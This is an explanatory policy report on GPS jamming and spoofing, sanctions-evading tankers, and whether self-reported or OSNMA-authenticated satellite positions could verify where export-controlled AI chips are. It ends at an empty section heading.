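Modern airliners feed GPS into many systems besides the navigation display, and a false position or time spreads to all of them. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if a crash is imminent. When the GPS position is wrong, the system checks the wrong part of the map. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes an American Airlines Boeing 777 over Pakistan whose alarm sounded "pull up!"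 at 32,000 feet, far above any terrain.

A false alarm is easy to recognise at that height but not near the ground. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin to airlines and regulators, records that some crews responded to false alarms with steep climbs that they had not agreed with air traffic control. Such a climb could put them in the path of another aircraft, and the terrain alarm takes priority over the collision warning. IATA also lists cases in which the system gives no alarm when it should.

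Aircraft clocks go wrong too, because a receiver calculates the time together with the position. Aircraft and controllers exchange some clearances as time-stamped text messages, and the aircraft's equipment may discard a message whose time stamp does not agree with its clock. EASA also lists fuel calculations and the flight management computer as dependent on the time or date. Its bulletin gives pilots who doubt their clock the phrase "request time check".

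Many receivers do not recover when the aircraft leaves the affected area. A receiver stores the satellites' orbit data for reuse, and after spoofing the stored data may be false, so the receiver can compute wrong positions even from genuine signals. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver may appear to have recovered but still give false information hours later, and that only a full reset makes it trustworthy again. Some airlines have had to send receivers back to the manufacturer. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery from interference took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases.

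This spreads the effect of spoofing far beyond the area where it happens. In an early 2025 bulletin about the North Atlantic, quoted by Aviation Week, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, said that spoofing usually occurs before aircraft reach the ocean, and that the aircraft's failure to recover in flight adds to the work of crews and controllers there. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), in OPSGROUP's report, doubted whether crews should use GPS at any point after spoofing, especially for satellite-guided approaches.

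The effects of interference on pilots may outlast the flight. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) lists effects that the FAA describes in its guide for pilots, including fatigue, mistrust of cockpit systems, and late or wrong responses to alerts. For example, a pilot who has heard many false terrain alarms may hesitate at the next one.

### What regulators have done

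EASA first published its bulletin in March 2022 and issued the fourth revision in July 2026. The new version adds standard radio phrases, including "GNSS pull up" for a crew that climbs because of a terrain alarm. In it, EASA also supports cockpit maps of recent interference and asks airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that the backup for any broken system does not itself depend on satellites. It asks air traffic control providers to consider keeping their ground beacons and instrument landing systems in service. None of this is mandatory, because EASA decided that interference was not an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive, though it did not rule out issuing one later.

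ICAO works through its member states, and some of them cause the interference. IATA calls military forces the most significant originators of deliberate interference with civil aviation and says that some states have continued despite ICAO's requests. The ICAO Assembly has also condemned interference with satellite navigation because it endangers safety, according to *Building Resilience to GNSS Jamming & Spoofing* (2025), a blog post. A paper on ICAO's website asks states to check that the equipment their aircraft must carry will work with the ground beacons they keep, and asks ICAO to prepare a package to help states limit the effects of interference, but neither step would stop the interference itself.

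The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had identified the threats but had not finished assessing the risks, and had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. The FAA can investigate an incident only after somebody reports it. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) adds that suitable monitoring tools exist, and that FAA officials gave budget constraints as a key reason for not having them. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

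GAO's examples show that the problem also occurs outside war zones. Interference near Dallas in 2022, which GAO classes as spoofing, delayed more than 230 departures. In 2012, a truck driver passing Newark airport accidentally disrupted its GPS equipment.

### Why most flights still arrive safely

Accidents have not risen in step with this interference. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a slightly lower rate than the year before. The most common kinds were tail strikes, landing gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground. On 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing people on board, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crash is still under investigation, and FlightSafety's account of the preliminary report does not attribute it to the jamming.

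Crews can usually do without GPS because they have other ways of finding their position. An inertial navigation system measures the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. Its error grows over time, but Ben Mohr of Honeywell told Aviation Week that it can work without GPS for quite long periods. Radio beacons on the ground also give a position, and instrument landing systems guide aircraft to the runway. Where controllers have radar, they can see the aircraft and give it headings. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), an article for EASA's community of operators, stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable, although the crew may not know at first whether the fault is in their aircraft or in the airspace.

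These instruments help only because people use them to look for errors. EASA tells crews to compare the satellite position with ground beacons and the satellite time with another clock, and to tell controllers when something is wrong. Pilots have a strong reason to do this because their lives depend on knowing where they are. Someone who has moved an AI chip to a forbidden country has no such reason, and may be the only person able to make the comparison.

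## What changes when the holder of the receiver wants a false position?

Everyone on board a ship wants to know its true position, and so do the owner and the coastguard. An officer who sees the ship plotted at an airport knows something is wrong, takes a radar fix and reports the interference. The ship's equipment passes on whatever position the receiver computes, unaltered, so analysts can count affected ships and aircraft from their broadcasts.

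The holder of a diverted chip wants to report a false position. Reporting the true one may lead to losing the chip or the business, or to a criminal charge, while a false one does the holder no harm unless someone finds out. The holder also controls the antenna, the building around it and the report that leaves the building. Outside interference affects only the signal and leaves the receiver, the report and the device's identity intact. The holder can attack whichever of these is weakest, so making the signal more secure may only move the cheating elsewhere.

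Methods for finding victims of jamming and spoofing don't work well on holders who falsify their own position. EASA's jamming filter detects problems that several aircraft in an area share. One cheating holder affects only one report, which such a filter would treat as a receiver fault and discard.

### Ships that evade sanctions

The best public evidence about holders who cheat comes from oil tankers. International law requires large ships to carry AIS, but Bethel and Daniel (2026) point out in *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* that the system has no independent check on what ships report. Daniel runs Windward, which sells such checks.

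US forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela on 10 December 2025. Until two days earlier, its AIS had shown it drifting off neighbouring Guyana for more than a month. SkyTruth monitors the environment from satellite images, and its *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) concluded that the positions had probably been false since 27 October. The track had already raised suspicion. AP's *US seizure of rogue oil tanker off Venezuela signals new crackdown* describes an improbable zigzag near the coast of Guyana.

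ABC News (2025) verified more than a dozen satellite images that showed Skipper off Venezuela, around 550 miles from its broadcast position. In two of them, it appeared to be loading crude at the José terminal. Matt Smith, an analyst at Kpler, told Scientific American that the images proved the broadcast position wrong.

Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela* gives a slightly different account, in which the ship disappeared from public tracking feeds between 7 November and 10 December. The accounts may differ because some feeds dropped positions that others kept, but they agree on where the ship really was.

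According to Inside GNSS, Skipper's AIS had earlier placed it repeatedly at Iraq's Basrah oil terminal, but the terminal's logs did not list it, and satellite images showed it at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port. SkyTruth dates a visit to Kharg to 8 July. Argus, which reports on commodity markets, quotes Guyana's maritime agency as saying that Skipper was also not entitled to the Guyanese flag it carried.

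Analysts call all this spoofing, but the images can't show whether the ship's receiver computed a wrong position or somebody replaced a correct one afterwards. The difference may not matter to an enforcement officer, but it matters to an engineer designing a safeguard, because authenticating satellite signals would help only in the first case.

Other tankers falsify their identity. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) follows the New Konk, which carried oil to North Korea in breach of UN sanctions. In October 2019 the ship stopped broadcasting its own identification numbers. The UN Panel of Experts monitoring the sanctions found it again in August 2020 by searching satellite images for a hull of the right size and shape. It was broadcasting the identity of another tanker, the Mouson 328, which was somewhere else. In April 2023 the New Konk's AIS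 went silent. Ten days later its AIS signal placed it off southern China, but a satellite image showed that it had never left its original location.

The tanker Rich Starry, under US sanctions for its links to Iranian oil, passed through the Strait of Hormuz several times in June 2026 while broadcasting the permanent number of a Norwegian ship, Bow Clipper. *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID* (Teige, 2026) summarises the investigation by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. The evidence was in the annual report of Bow Clipper's owner, Odfjell, which records that an Indian yard dismantled the ship in 2025. Teige also looked up both numbers in a commercial shipping database. Only Rich Starry's own number brought up the sanctions, so a bank that checked only the broadcast number would have missed them.

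### A tanker that may not exist

On Sunday 22 November 2026, MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites showed a very large Iranian tanker, Khat Shekan ("Line Breaker"), leaving the Persian Gulf. By Monday its signals placed it beyond the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. No Iranian tanker had done this since the United States reimposed the blockade in July.

The position was very likely false, and there may be no such ship. Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) reported this on the Sunday, before the signals had crossed the blockade line. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the reasons. The ship had no permanent number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and the IMO's database had no entry for its radio identity. It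 had no voyages before that Sunday, and several tracking services didn't list it at all.

This evidence is weaker than the images of Skipper because it consists of missing records rather than a photograph of empty sea. But a laden supertanker with no number, no past voyages and no entry in the main databases would be extraordinary, and the published accounts include no sighting of one. Analysts quoted by Bloomberg suspect that Tehran wanted to show it could make monitoring harder. If so, the aim was to make trackers doubt everything else on the map rather than to hide a ship.

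AI chips would be better protected than ships against false identities. AIS has no cryptographic proof of identity, whereas attestation should expose an invented chip or one using a scrapped chip's number. The ship cases that carry over to chips are therefore those in which a correctly identified ship appeared in the wrong position.

They also work less well for chips than for ships. Skipper's false positions were detectable partly because they showed it moving in a way that ships don't move, and a tanker is large enough to photograph from space and has to call at ports that keep logs. An installed chip normally stays in place, so a false report only has to repeat the same plausible position every day. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not which chips are inside.

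Even for ships, the known cases are only those that somebody caught. Hastings and colleagues put North Korea's fleet at up to 750 vessels and say nobody will ever know the exact number. Many ships also hide by not reporting their positions. Bethel and Daniel report that on 21 April 2026, Windward found 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which 74 were transmitting AIS. Some of the silent ships were probably avoiding attack, so a regulator couldn't treat silence there as proof of guilt.

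### Fishing boats and lorries

Regulators of fishing and road transport have long required position reports from people with a reason to falsify them, and have written their rules with cheating in mind.

The European Union's fisheries control regulation of 2009 requires most fishing vessels of 12 metres or more to carry a device that automatically reports their identity and position to the authorities, as part of the vessel monitoring system. A skipper who fishes in closed waters benefits if the device reports a false position or nothing at all. The regulation therefore required member states to compare the reported positions with satellite images where this was worth the cost. Patrol ships and aircraft also check positions, and inspectors in port compare the catch with the logbook. If the device breaks down, the master has to send positions by other means, and the boat may not leave port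 again until the device works. Failing to report therefore has consequences for the holder that it does not have under AIS.

Governments generally keep fishing reports confidential, so outsiders can't search them for false tracks as they do with AIS data. There is therefore more public information about how authorities test the reports than about how often the reports are false.

The same problem arises on land with the tachograph, a recorder that European law requires in most heavy lorries. It logs driving and rest times, because drivers may work only limited hours. A haulier who can hide some of the driving delivers sooner and more cheaply. The falsified item is therefore usually the record of movement or the driver's identity, not the lorry's position.

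Newer tachographs compare the movement measured by a sensor on the gearbox with the movement implied by satellite positions, and log an event when the two disagree. The haulier controls the lorry and so could try to interfere with both the sensor and the satellite receiver. This is one reason the latest models also use OSNMA to authenticate Galileo's navigation message.

European law backs up the electronics in lorries with inspections. Technicians seal the equipment, approved workshops must inspect it at least every two years, and police can stop a lorry at the roadside and look for broken seals. Investigators can also compare a suspicious record with toll, fuel and loading documents. Roadside checks are possible because lorries eventually pass officers on public roads, whereas data centres are private buildings that an inspector needs permission or legal power to enter.

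### Trackers that the smuggler does not know about

US investigators can also deal with a holder who would cheat by tracking chips without the holder's knowledge. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China, but only in selected shipments under investigation (carried by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge, and five others in the server trade said they knew of the practice.

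The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case involving Dell servers with Nvidia chips, two people described larger trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, typically takes part in the tracking. Agents sometimes obtain a warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) notes that the method is decades old but relatively new for semiconductors. In 1985, customs officers at a Houston airport hid a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

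Keeping a tracker secret replaces the tamper-proofing it would need if the holder knew about it. A smuggler who doesn't know about the device has no reason to falsify its position, so even a simple tracker can give good evidence.

Some smugglers already knew about the trackers when Reuters published its report. Two China-based resellers of controlled chips said they regularly searched diverted servers for them. A US affidavit from the same month quotes one alleged conspirator telling another to check a batch of Nvidia-equipped servers for trackers: "you must look for it carefully". Trackers may still work, because searching takes time and can miss a device. Even a tracker that a smuggler finds and removes has recorded the journey up to that point.

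Reuters could not find out how often US authorities hide trackers in chip shipments, but the method can't become a general location check. A government that had to track every exported chip would have to tell manufacturers, buyers and foreign regulators, so the holder would know about the tracker. A tracker in a cardboard box also stops showing where the chip is once someone throws the box away, and a regulator may want to know the chip's location for years.

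### Three classes of adversary

How much protection a location report needs depends on who is holding the chip. Researchers on chip governance sort holders with a classification from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. CNAS uses "adversary" in the sense of computer security, for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism. A company dodging a regulation counts, even in a friendly country. IAPS applies the three classes to location:

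| Class | Resources and attitude to being caught | IAPS's examples | Is a self-reported position enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid discovery | US technology companies | probably |
| Covertly adversarial | will spend substantially but still wants to avoid discovery | international shell companies, firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments | no |
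| Openly adversarial | will spend very heavily and does not mind discovery | rogue states and their intelligence agencies | no |

For the first class, IAPS thinks that an accurate but insecure method such as GPS is probably good enough. These firms gain little from moving a chip, lack the specialists who could falsify its position, and would risk their reputation with regulators. The threat of punishment is the main deterrent, and the position report serves only as a reminder of it.

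For the other two classes, IAPS says a method must be secure as well as accurate, and self-reported GPS is not secure. Export control exists mainly because of these two classes. Skipper's operators fit the second, since they put effort into concealment and lost the ship when the concealment failed. Khat Shekan, if Iran was behind it, fits the third, because the name "Line Breaker" suggests that whoever invented it didn't mind being found out.

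A holder's class can also change. A cloud company in a permitted country may be minimally adversarial when it buys its chips and covertly adversarial two years later, when a buyer offers a high price for them. A regulator who assigned the class only at the time of sale would keep relying on the company's location reports after they were no longer trustworthy.

CNAS describes tamper-evident devices as a middle way between trusting the holder and building a chip that nobody can tamper with. An attack on such a device can still succeed, but it leaves lasting marks that an inspector can see, as with the seals on a tachograph. CNAS thinks this could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. It suits holders in the covert class, who fear discovery, but an openly adversarial holder would refuse the inspection.

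### Do weak checks catch careless smugglers?

Some supporters of location verification think this standard is too strict, because most smugglers are not intelligence agencies. IAPS argues that "something is better than nothing" and compares an insecure check to a spam filter, which stops crude messages but misses clever ones. Some cheats will make mistakes, and others will find the deception too expensive to keep up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* likewise argues that an imperfect check would raise a smuggler's risk of being caught and give enforcement officers an early signal.

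There is evidence that smugglers can be careless. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points to warehouses full of Nvidia chips for sale on Chinese websites. The foundation is a think tank that supports a bill to require location checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the foundation, Nvidia also objects that location checks are not foolproof. Customs inspections are not foolproof either, so this is a poor reason to have no location checks.

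The open trade in Shenzhen is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because vendors there have little to fear from American export officers. They might still take great care over a feature that could expose a supplier abroad or disable the goods. Some resellers search servers for trackers, so at least some people in this trade adapt when they learn of a check.

The number of diverted chips that a position check exposes depends on how many of them careless smugglers hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose smugglers have diverted 100 of 1,000 exported chips, or 10%. Every chip reports its own position, and only careful smugglers falsify the report to show the permitted address. If careless smugglers hold half of the diverted chips, the check exposes 50. The other 950 chips all report a permitted address, but 50 of them, or 5.3%, are somewhere else. If careless smugglers hold only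 a tenth, the check exposes 10, and 90 of the remaining 990, or 9.1%, are diverted.

In general, if *d* is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted and *c* the share of those whose holders are careless, the chance that a chip with a good report is diverted is

$$P(\text{diverted}\mid\text{good report}) = \frac{d(1-c)}{1-dc}$$

When *c* is close to zero, this is about *d*, and a good report gives the regulator almost no information. Nobody has published an estimate of *c*, and *c* would probably fall once smugglers learned how the check worked.

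The example also shows that reports of forbidden and permitted places should be treated differently. A chip that reports a forbidden place is worth investigating because its holder has no reason to fake that position, though interference by a third party could produce it. A report of a permitted place doesn't establish that the chip is there, because the holder could have faked it, as with Skipper's reported position off Guyana.

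A weak check is therefore useful as a source of leads, as the spam-filter argument implies, but it does harm when regulators treat a good report as clearance. CNAS proposes giving chip firms that build in security features easier access to export markets, and IAPS hopes that location checks will reduce the need for bans on whole countries. If a government relaxed its controls in return for self-reported positions, careful smugglers would gain the most, because they could buy more chips and would appear to comply.

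IAPS's optimism about imperfect checks also rests mainly on delay-based location verification, in which trusted landmark servers time a chip's replies. IAPS expects these checks to deter even most covert adversaries, who would struggle to keep every measurement consistent. With self-reported GPS, the holder's own equipment makes the only measurement, so the regulator has nothing to compare it with.

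## How does authentication of the navigation message work, and what does it leave unproved?

A regulator has to trust five links, and signal authentication can strengthen only the first, the signal itself. On 24 July 2025 the European Union declared Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) operational. This free service lets a receiver check whether the navigation message came from the Galileo satellites and arrived unaltered. It had been on public trial since November 2021, according to *From Testing to Operations* (2025), a notice from the EU's space agency, EUSPA.

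The simplest way to prove where data came from is a digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key that nobody else has and anyone can check with the matching public key. But signatures are long, and Galileo had little room for them. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) allots OSNMA 40 bits in every two-second page of the message, or 20 bits per second. At that rate, a common 512-bit signature would take 26 seconds to send.

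A message authentication code (MAC), a checksum computed from the data and a secret key, can be much shorter than a digital signature. Only someone with the key can compute it, but checking it requires the same key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, and Galileo can't share a secret with billions of users.

OSNMA avoids this problem with a protocol called TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication). Galileo computes the code with an unpublished key, broadcasts the code, and then publishes the key. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new codes made with it.

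### A chain of keys, published backwards

Galileo's operators generate the keys as a chain so that a receiver can check that a newly published key comes from Galileo and not from a forger. They start from the last key and repeatedly apply a one-way function *F*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Applying *F* to each key gives the key before it in the chain.

As a simplified example, suppose *F* squares a two-digit number and keeps the last two digits, and the operators choose 37 as the last key. Applying *F* repeatedly gives 69, 61 and 21. The operators publish the keys in reverse order, starting with 21 and ending with 37. A receiver that already trusts 21 receives 61, squares it to get 3,721, and checks that the last two digits are 21. With two-digit keys, a forger could find a number that fits by trying all hundred candidates. Galileo's sample configurations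 use 128-bit keys, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

The real function, as given in the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024), is

$$K_i = F(K_{i+1}) = \mathrm{trunc}_{128}\big(\mathrm{hash}(K_{i+1}\,\|\,T_i\,\|\,\alpha)\big)$$

Here $K_i$ is key number *i*, $T_i$ is the Galileo time at the start of the half-minute in which the satellites broadcast that key, and $\alpha$ is an unpredictable number specific to the chain. The sign $\|$ joins items end to end. The hash is a one-way function, either SHA-256 or SHA3-256, and "trunc" keeps the first 128 bits of its output.

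A receiver that has already verified key *j* can check any later key *i* by applying *F* exactly *i* − *j* times:

$$K_j = F^{\,i-j}(K_i)$$

Galileo uses one key every 30 seconds, so a receiver that was off for a day applies the function 2,880 times, which takes very little computation. A receiver that misses a key because of poor reception can compute it from any later one.

The receiver has no earlier key against which to check the first key in the chain, the root key. Galileo therefore signs the root key with a digital signature, which the receiver checks with Galileo's public key. That one signature authenticates every key in the chain, which is how OSNMA can fit digital signatures into 20 bits per second.

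The receiver must also know that it has the right public key. It can download the key, with certificates, from the European GNSS Service Centre, Galileo's contact point for users. It can also receive the key from the satellites, but a forger could broadcast a public key too. To check a broadcast key, the receiver stores the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash that summarises a set of public keys. It hashes the new key, combines the result in turn with four other hashes sent by the satellites, and compares the outcome with the stored root. The operators expect to replace the root less than once in ten years.

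All the cryptography depends on a few values in the receiver's memory. The European Union's guidelines make the receiver, or the system containing it, responsible for keeping these values intact, but a dishonest holder has no reason to protect them.

### From data to tag to key

The short code that protects the data is called a tag:

$$t = \mathrm{trunc}_{40}\big(\mathrm{MAC}_{K}(m)\big)$$

The message *m* contains the navigation data, the time, the satellite's number and a flag for the service's status. The MAC function combines *m* with the key *K*, and Galileo keeps only the first 40 bits of the result.

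Suppose a satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data between 12:00:00 and 12:00:30, Galileo time. The rest goes as follows:

1. Between 12:00:30 and 12:01:00 the satellites broadcast the tag for those data. The receiver stores it but can't check it yet.
2. Between 12:01:00 and 12:01:30 they broadcast the key.
3. The receiver applies *F* to the key and compares the result with a key that it has already verified.
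4. It computes the tag itself from the stored data and the verified key. If its tag matches the stored one, it accepts the data as authentic.

The receiver therefore waits about a minute and a half from the start of the data. Not every satellite broadcasts tags, but those that do also send tags for other satellites' data, so a receiver can authenticate a satellite that sends no tags.

To pass off false data, a forger has to send a matching tag before the key is public, so the forger can only guess the tag. A 40-bit tag has 2⁴⁰ possible values, so a random guess has about a 1 in 10¹² chance of success. The forger can't test guesses privately, because testing one requires the key. At one guess every 30 seconds, a success would take about a million years on average, and every wrong guess causes a failed check in the receiver.

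The service definition requires at least 40 bits of authentication tag. If Galileo ever sent shorter tags, a receiver would have to verify several for the same data until their combined length reached 40 bits.

### Why the receiver needs its own clock

This works only if the receiver can confirm that the tag arrived before Galileo published the key, because once the key is public, anyone can compute a correct tag for any data. If the receiver's clock ran an hour slow, a tag forged with an hour-old key would pass every cryptographic check.

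For ordinary tags, the European Union therefore sets a synchronisation limit $T_L$ of 30 seconds, and the receiver's clock may differ from Galileo time by less than half of that:

$$B < \frac{T_L}{2} = 15\ \text{seconds}$$

The limit is half because two errors can add up. The receiver's clock may be almost 15 seconds behind, and the receiver also accepts a signal whose time stamp differs from its clock by up to 15 seconds. Even then, the tag arrives less than 30 seconds late, while its key is still secret.

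Receivers with poorer clocks can use a second kind of tag, for which Galileo waits another five minutes before it publishes the key. The clock may then be wrong by up to 165 seconds in either direction. If the error could be larger, the receiver must not use OSNMA at all. The European GNSS Service Centre's launch announcement, *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*, gives a looser requirement, a trusted time source accurate to at least five minutes, but engineers should follow the guidelines.

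The clock has to be independent of the satellite signal, or the receiver would be using the signal to check itself. Even a time computed from authenticated data doesn't qualify, because that time is not itself authenticated. The European Union's guidelines point out that a receiver takes a risk if it resets its clock from such a time.

The receiver can keep time with a battery-powered quartz clock. A clock that gains or loses ten parts in a million drifts by 0.86 seconds a day and reaches the 15-second limit after about 17 days without correction. Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues discuss suitable crystal oscillators in *It's Galileo time*. The receiver can also get the time over a secure network connection, which is usually accurate to tens of milliseconds. But a data centre's network belongs to the holder, so a regulator would need a time source that the holder can't alter.

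### Authentic data, unproved arrival times

OSNMA stops a forger who makes up the contents of the navigation message. A receiver that accepted only authenticated data would never store the false orbit data that can keep misleading aircraft after spoofing ends.

OSNMA protects the satellites' coordinates but not the other input to the range equation, the measured range $\rho_i$, which comes from the arrival time of the ranging code. The European Union says in an annex to its guidelines that the position "cannot be considered authenticated" because the receiver computes it from unverified ranges. A table in the service definition likewise has a "yes" for data and a "no" for ranging.

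In the example of the two beacons on a road, message authentication would let the receiver verify each beacon's coordinates. But if it measured 1,600 metres to beacon A instead of 1,300, it would still place itself 150 metres from its true position, even though every authentication tag was correct.

The message also contains nothing about where it is received. A satellite sends the same bits to everyone below it. Receivers in Gdańsk and Kaliningrad, 100 kilometres apart, see practically the same satellites at any moment, so they collect the same messages, tags and keys. Only the arrival times differ, by at most a third of a millisecond. The clock check in OSNMA allows an error of 15 seconds, about 45,000 times as long. The check shows that a tag is recent enough to trust, but it wasn't designed to locate the receiver.

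For the same reason OSNMA does not exclude replay. The content of a replayed signal is genuine, so its tags are correct.

OSNMA makes replay harder because nobody can predict the tags or the next key, so nobody can prepare a complete signal in advance. The European Union suggests that receivers use these unpredictable bits to detect replay, and it gives examples of other checks. A receiver can look for abnormal signal power, sudden jumps in position, or a computed time that disagrees with its own clock. With several antennas, it can tell which direction a signal comes from. A vehicle can compare its position with readings from a motion sensor, and manufacturers can protect the receiver and antenna against tampering.

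These checks are all optional, and each manufacturer decides how its receivers use the result of OSNMA when computing a position. The European Union says in the service definition that it does not intend, at this stage, to certify receivers for OSNMA. Two products that both advertise the service can therefore protect their users very differently. A remote regulator has the further problem that the receiver runs these checks on the chip holder's premises. Comparing the satellite position with a motion sensor also can't reveal much when the machine never moves.

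A regulator, unlike a ship's officer, has to judge a signal that another device received. Anyone can check a digital signature years later, but a tag is convincing only to a receiver that held it before the key was released. Once the key is out, half a minute after the tag, anyone can compute the same tag, so a stored record of data, tag and key doesn't prove that a particular device received the signal. The regulator would still have to trust the receiver's account of what it heard and when. The missing property is called non-repudiation. In the service definition, the European Union mentions it only for Galileo's Public Regulated Service, which is restricted to authorised government users.

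The operators are less careful in their publicity than in their technical documents. In its notice, EUSPA promises the road transport sector "authenticated, tamper-proof satellite navigation data". The European GNSS Service Centre says in its launch announcement that receivers can verify the authenticity of "the position and time data". That is correct if it means the satellites' positions and clocks, but a reader could easily take it to mean the receiver's position, which the guidelines rule out.

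### Jamming, and failures without a forger

OSNMA doesn't help against jamming, as the Service Centre states. A field study in eastern Estonia suggests that interference can disable authentication even while positioning still works.

Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute set up a stationary receiver there during real jamming and recorded both the raw radio signal and the receiver's logs. According to their abstract, reproduced in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), the receiver never completely lost track of the satellites, but its position became less accurate. Authentication still failed for some satellites, and its overall availability fell during the jamming, even though there was no spoofing.

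RNTF's summary blames the drop in availability on strong, high-power jamming, but the researchers call the conditions moderate. That is more worrying, because moderate interference covers a much larger area than the strongest kind. The mechanism is plausible, since a receiver can pick a known code out of heavy noise, but to check a tag it must read unknown bits correctly and discard any page of the message that fails a checksum. The abstract gives no figure for the drop and covers one campaign with a fixed receiver, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

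Short gaps in authentication need not matter much, because orbit data stay valid for some time and the European Union expects a receiver to keep using the last authenticated set until it expires. The receiver combines those data with ranges that it measures anew each time, and those ranges are unauthenticated even when there is no gap.

In rare cases a tag can also fail on genuine, undisturbed data. According to the service definition, a status flag may differ between two of Galileo's frequencies within the same half-minute, and the check then fails for that satellite. The operators plan to change this. Until then, a failed tag doesn't prove forgery, and a regulator who assumed it did would sometimes accuse an honest holder.

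### The service in operation

The European Union commits to targets for the service, calculated over a year. During at least 95% of half-minute intervals, a receiver anywhere should get tags for the four Galileo satellites that a position requires. The other 5%, which includes planned maintenance, adds up to about 18 days a year. The target for getting tags for every Galileo satellite in view is 80% of ten-minute intervals. Local interference does not count against these targets.

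Galileo met all of them from January to March 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026). The operators also promise to announce an unplanned outage within 30 hours of confirming it. Someone relying on authenticated reports might therefore wait more than a day to learn that an outage at Galileo caused a gap.

The first authenticated position takes longer than the later ones, and how long depends on what the receiver has stored. The service definition gives these times, which apply in 95% of cases and assume a well-designed receiver:

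| What the receiver already has | Ordinary tags | Tags for poorer clocks |
|---|---|---|
| public key and a verified chain key | 130 seconds | 460 seconds |
| public key only | 300 seconds | 520 seconds |
| neither | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours |

Galileo broadcasts the public key only every six hours, which explains the last row. A receiver with an internet connection can download the key instead. These times would matter to a driver who has just started a car, but not to a regulator who wanted to check a chip once a day.

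The first large-scale use of OSNMA is in lorries. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) records that since December 2025 every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a smart tachograph with OSNMA. Because hauliers may want to deceive the device, PATROL, an EU-supported project that built OSNMA into tachographs, combined it with other techniques against spoofing. The review doesn't give the number of forgeries OSNMA has caught, so its effect on cheating is still unmeasured.

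Other products are following. The Japanese company Furuno has presented a timing receiver for critical infrastructure, and the chip maker Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as wearables and asset trackers. Hardware that can authenticate navigation messages is therefore becoming available in small sizes, though the method still has limits.

The operators plan to authenticate more of Galileo's data, and GPS messages as well, which would let receivers use satellites from both systems with authenticated data. A separate service will authenticate the ranging code. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute positions during a two-hour test on 16 September 2026, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026).

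### Japan, China and the augmentation systems

QZSS, Japan's regional satellite system for East Asia and Oceania, began authenticating navigation messages in 2024 and also covers GPS and Galileo messages. It signs the data directly with digital signatures instead of using tags and delayed keys. A receiver can therefore check a message without first proving that it arrived before a deadline, and the signature remains good evidence afterwards. However, signatures are much longer than tags, so they take up more of the signal's data capacity.

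Chinese researchers have published authentication designs for BeiDou based on China's national cryptographic standards. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes Galileo as the first global system with authentication in its open service, so BeiDou's open service had none in July 2025.

Augmentation systems such as the American WAAS and the European EGNOS broadcast corrections to GPS from geostationary satellites, chiefly for aircraft. Engineers have studied TESLA for these systems too, because their channels also have low data rates. Authentication would show that a correction was genuine.

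None of these schemes authenticates the signal's arrival time, so a correct signature is no better than a correct tag at showing where the receiver was. The choice between signatures and delayed keys does affect how long a receiver waits and whether a record can convince a third party.

### How many ships and aircraft can use it?

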